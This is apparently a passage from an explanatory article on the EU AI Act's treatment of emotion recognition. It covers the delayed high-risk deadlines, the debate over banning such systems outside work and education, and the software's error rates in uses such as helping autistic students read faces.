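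These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* both give the new starting date for this group of high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The ban at work and in education still applies, as does data protection law.

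### The argument over permitted uses

In comments to the Dutch regulator, EPIC (2024), a US privacy organisation, argued that governments should ban emotion recognition in all contexts. In 2021, two EU data protection bodies had called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and proposed banning it except for purposes such as health and research.

Their strong point is that the AI Act's first reason for the ban, the weak scientific basis, applies as much to a shop or a concert as to an office. Only the second reason, the imbalance of power, sets the office apart. But someone stopped by the police is in a weaker position than most employees, and the Act classes police use as high-risk rather than banning it.

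Supporters of the permitted uses reply that these uses have different stakes and alternatives. The Commission accepts that emotion recognition has benefits in safety and medical care, and mentions helping autistic employees and students to understand the emotions of colleagues. It also describes call centres that detect angry customers to help staff cope with them. A false alarm in a call centre may take only a few minutes of a supervisor's time. Dupré and colleagues note that software takes much less time and labour than human coding, which matters to researchers who need to process thousands of clips.

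These arguments work best when an error does little harm or someone can correct it. A researcher can check a sample of clips by hand, and a call-centre worker can hear whether the customer is angry. An autistic student who relies on the software because faces are hard to read is less likely to notice a mistake. With AFFDEX's error rates, the software would often label a frightened or disgusted classmate as happy. An application that reported "smiling" instead would make fewer mistakes, and the student could ask the classmate what the smile meant.
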